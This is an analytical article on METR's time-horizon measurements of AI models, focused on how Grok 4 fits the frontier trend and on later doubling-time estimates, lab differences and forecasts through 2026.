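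This calculation uses a single model in place of METR's fitted line, which averages over many models, so the result depends on which model is chosen. The table repeats the calculation from two of OpenAI's models. It omits one combination because the 109-day rate doesn't apply to a model from 2023.

| Starting model | 196-day doubling | 165-day doubling | 109-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (5.4 minutes, March 2023) | 108 minutes | 190 minutes | – |
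| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes, February 2025) | 90 minutes | 99 minutes | 132 minutes |
| o3 (94 minutes, April 2025) | 127 minutes | 134 minutes | 160 minutes |

Grok 4's time horizon looks close to what the trend predicts when extrapolated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a little below what it predicts from o3. All eight predictions fall within Grok 4's confidence interval of 48 to 235 minutes.

Grok 4 can also be compared with a line drawn between models released before and after it. On a logarithmic scale, the line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (289 minutes, November 2025) passes through a time horizon of 126 minutes on Grok 4's release date, and the line from o3 to GPT-5 passes through 125 minutes. Grok 4's time horizon was about 13% below both lines, or three to six weeks behind them.

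This was an easy test to pass. Grok 4's interval alone only rules out a doubling time shorter than about 65 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the two models' errors have a correlation of about 0.8, as Grok 4's and o3's seem to, the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Grok 4 is anywhere from 80 to 500 days. That range rules out zero growth, but it includes every rate METR has published for the TH1 suite and many slower ones.

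The agreement is at least not circular. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate time horizons, so the method doesn't push a new model's estimate towards the trend line.

### Labs missing from the frontier line

METR fits its trend only to models that set a record when they came out, which 17 of the 33 models on TH1 did. This makes sense for tracking the best available capability, but it leaves out models from labs that fall behind, so those models don't lower the trend.

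Grok 4 itself came close to being excluded from the frontier trend. If METR had measured it at 90 minutes, it would have been just behind o3 and not counted as a record. A disappointing result from xAI would therefore have left the trend unchanged. The trend did not depend much on xAI's success either, since Claude Opus 4.1 reached 114 minutes less than four weeks after Grok 4's release.

For labs with several measured models, METR's TH1 figures allow a rough check of the claim that each lab follows its own exponential. OpenAI's best time horizon rose from 94 minutes with o3 in April 2025 to 173 minutes with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, doubling in about eight months. Anthropic's rose from 56 minutes in February to 289 in November, doubling in less than four months. The smooth frontier trend that year combined two companies improving at quite different rates. The estimates are noisy, especially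 for Claude Opus 4.5, whose interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes. OpenAI's progress looks much more regular over a longer period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its doubling time was 196 days, the same as METR's long-run figure for the frontier.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined one company's progress in far more detail. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports its central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison he describes uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of time horizons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, progress at a leading lab does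 not follow a single exponential. METR has published no comparable study of xAI.

### Google and the Chinese labs

Google is the clearest example of a lab behind the frontier in mid-2025. METR estimated a time horizon of 39 minutes on TH1 for the June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the 92 minutes it had announced for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. Gemini was even behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than three months older.

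This puts Gemini 2.5 Pro between five and seven months behind the trend, depending on the doubling time. A trend line starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have passed Gemini's 39 minutes about three months before Claude's release with a 196-day doubling time, or about two months before with a 109-day doubling time. The rest of the lag is the time between the two models' releases.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap to o3 is too large to be noise. It is about 0.86 on a logarithmic scale, while the standard error implied by METR's comparison of Grok 4 with o3 was about 0.22. However, Google's lag was specific to this kind of work. Forum users noted at the time that Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of o3 on Olympiad mathematics.

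METR's log of measurements also includes several models from Chinese companies. METR added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen models in June, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November. The DeepSeek and Qwen models never had the longest time horizon, so they did not affect the frontier trend.

Open-weight models are harder for METR to evaluate because it has to find a company that runs them correctly and reliably. The company must also keep no data, since some of METR's tasks are private.

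METR added Google's Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, after its move to TH1.1. The measurements of Google's models are therefore split between two suites, which makes it hard to calculate how fast their time horizons have grown.

By then it had also become hard to say how far behind any lab was. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the test could barely distinguish between levels of capability in that range. At a doubling time of 131 days, METR's TH1.1 figure for models since 2023, the interval covers almost 16 months of progress.

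### Later Grok models

In September 2026, METR's page listed Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon, so xAI was not the only developer with unmeasured models. The page's update log had no Grok model after Grok 4.

METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting autonomously. It measures some other models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR publishes a result once the model is public and it is confident in its estimate, which is sometimes long after it started work.

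The missing results are therefore not evidence that xAI fell behind, but they limit what the frontier trend can show about labs in general. The line would be too low at any point when the best model was one METR had not measured, and it would look the same whether an unmeasured lab had kept up or was far behind.

### Reinforcement learning at pretraining scale

Grok 4 was also a test of a training strategy. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, which traditionally used most of the computing power, and later refine it with reinforcement learning. xAI wrote in its launch post that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) took this to mean equal spending on both stages and called it an industry first. xAI's wording is less specific, and the post gives no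 amount for either stage.

The post also describes a sixfold gain in training efficiency and a much larger collection of problems with checkable answers, extending beyond mathematics and code. It says the training run used more than ten times the compute "used previously", without specifying by whom. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the comparison is with Grok 3. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more reinforcement learning compute than any rival model. The comparison with Grok 3 is easier to believe, since xAI knew how much compute it had used itself but could only estimate its competitors' use.

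Grok 4's time horizon was slightly below the lines between its neighbours. It should have been far above the trend if that much extra reinforcement learning were enough to produce a leap. This is only weak evidence about the strategy as a whole, because xAI may have used its compute less efficiently than its rivals, and training for reasoning in many subjects may help little with METR's software tasks.

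Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reached a similar conclusion from the wider record in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025). He recalled seeing reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, in which greatly scaled-up reinforcement learning and large training runs might have produced a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, the best model METR had measured, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

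Greenblatt wrote that progress in 2025 had involved no "very large jumps", despite large increases in reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He thought a single boost from o3, followed by a return to roughly the old rate, could explain the faster pace. Grok 4 fits that reading, though he does not discuss it by name. It was released 84 days after o3, and its time horizon was only 16% longer.

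He therefore lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. Steady progress on METR's tasks made him more confident that the trend would last, which partly offset the lack of a leap. He expected a doubling time of around 170 days over the following two years.

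### The trend after Grok 4

Most of the doubling times METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026 were shorter. The table shows them, with METR's 95% confidence intervals where available.

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure for TH1.1 uses TH1 estimates for models from before 2023. For later models, the trend became steeper because the enlarged suite lowered METR's estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised those for recent models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the change comes from the test rather than faster progress. Grok 4 has no TH1.1 estimate, so it does not affect the post-2023 trend for that suite.

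Other evidence suggests that progress had sped up before Grok 4. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, around when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning may therefore have made the trend steeper without causing a leap in any single model.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued after the TH1.1 release that this faster growth would probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. Scaling it up further would then require a much larger increase in total compute. A lab that spends 5% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining can increase it tenfold by raising its total training compute by about 43%. A lab that spends equally on both, as xAI claimed to have done for Grok 4, would need 5.5 times as much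 total compute for the same increase.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR published a new update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then METR needed longer tasks, because it considered TH1.1 estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

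These two figures agree. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, a doubling every 3.6 months gives about 45 hours by the date of the update. Greenblatt's expected doubling time of 170 days would have given about 15 hours. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of that year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was around 40. The trend was therefore faster than either of them had thought most likely.

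The longer tasks make the exact rate less certain, because most of their human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler found METR's doubling time robust to errors in human times but could not test one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most capable people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, so the newest models' time horizons would be too low and the true trend would be steeper than METR's estimate.

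The November trend also applies to work whose results can be checked. METR added open-ended tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on them. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Faisal also describes how the investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate time horizons on the companies' real work. Naam's estimates, for an 80% success rate, were about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. The similar shortfall at both companies suggests that the kind of work matters more here than which lab built the model.
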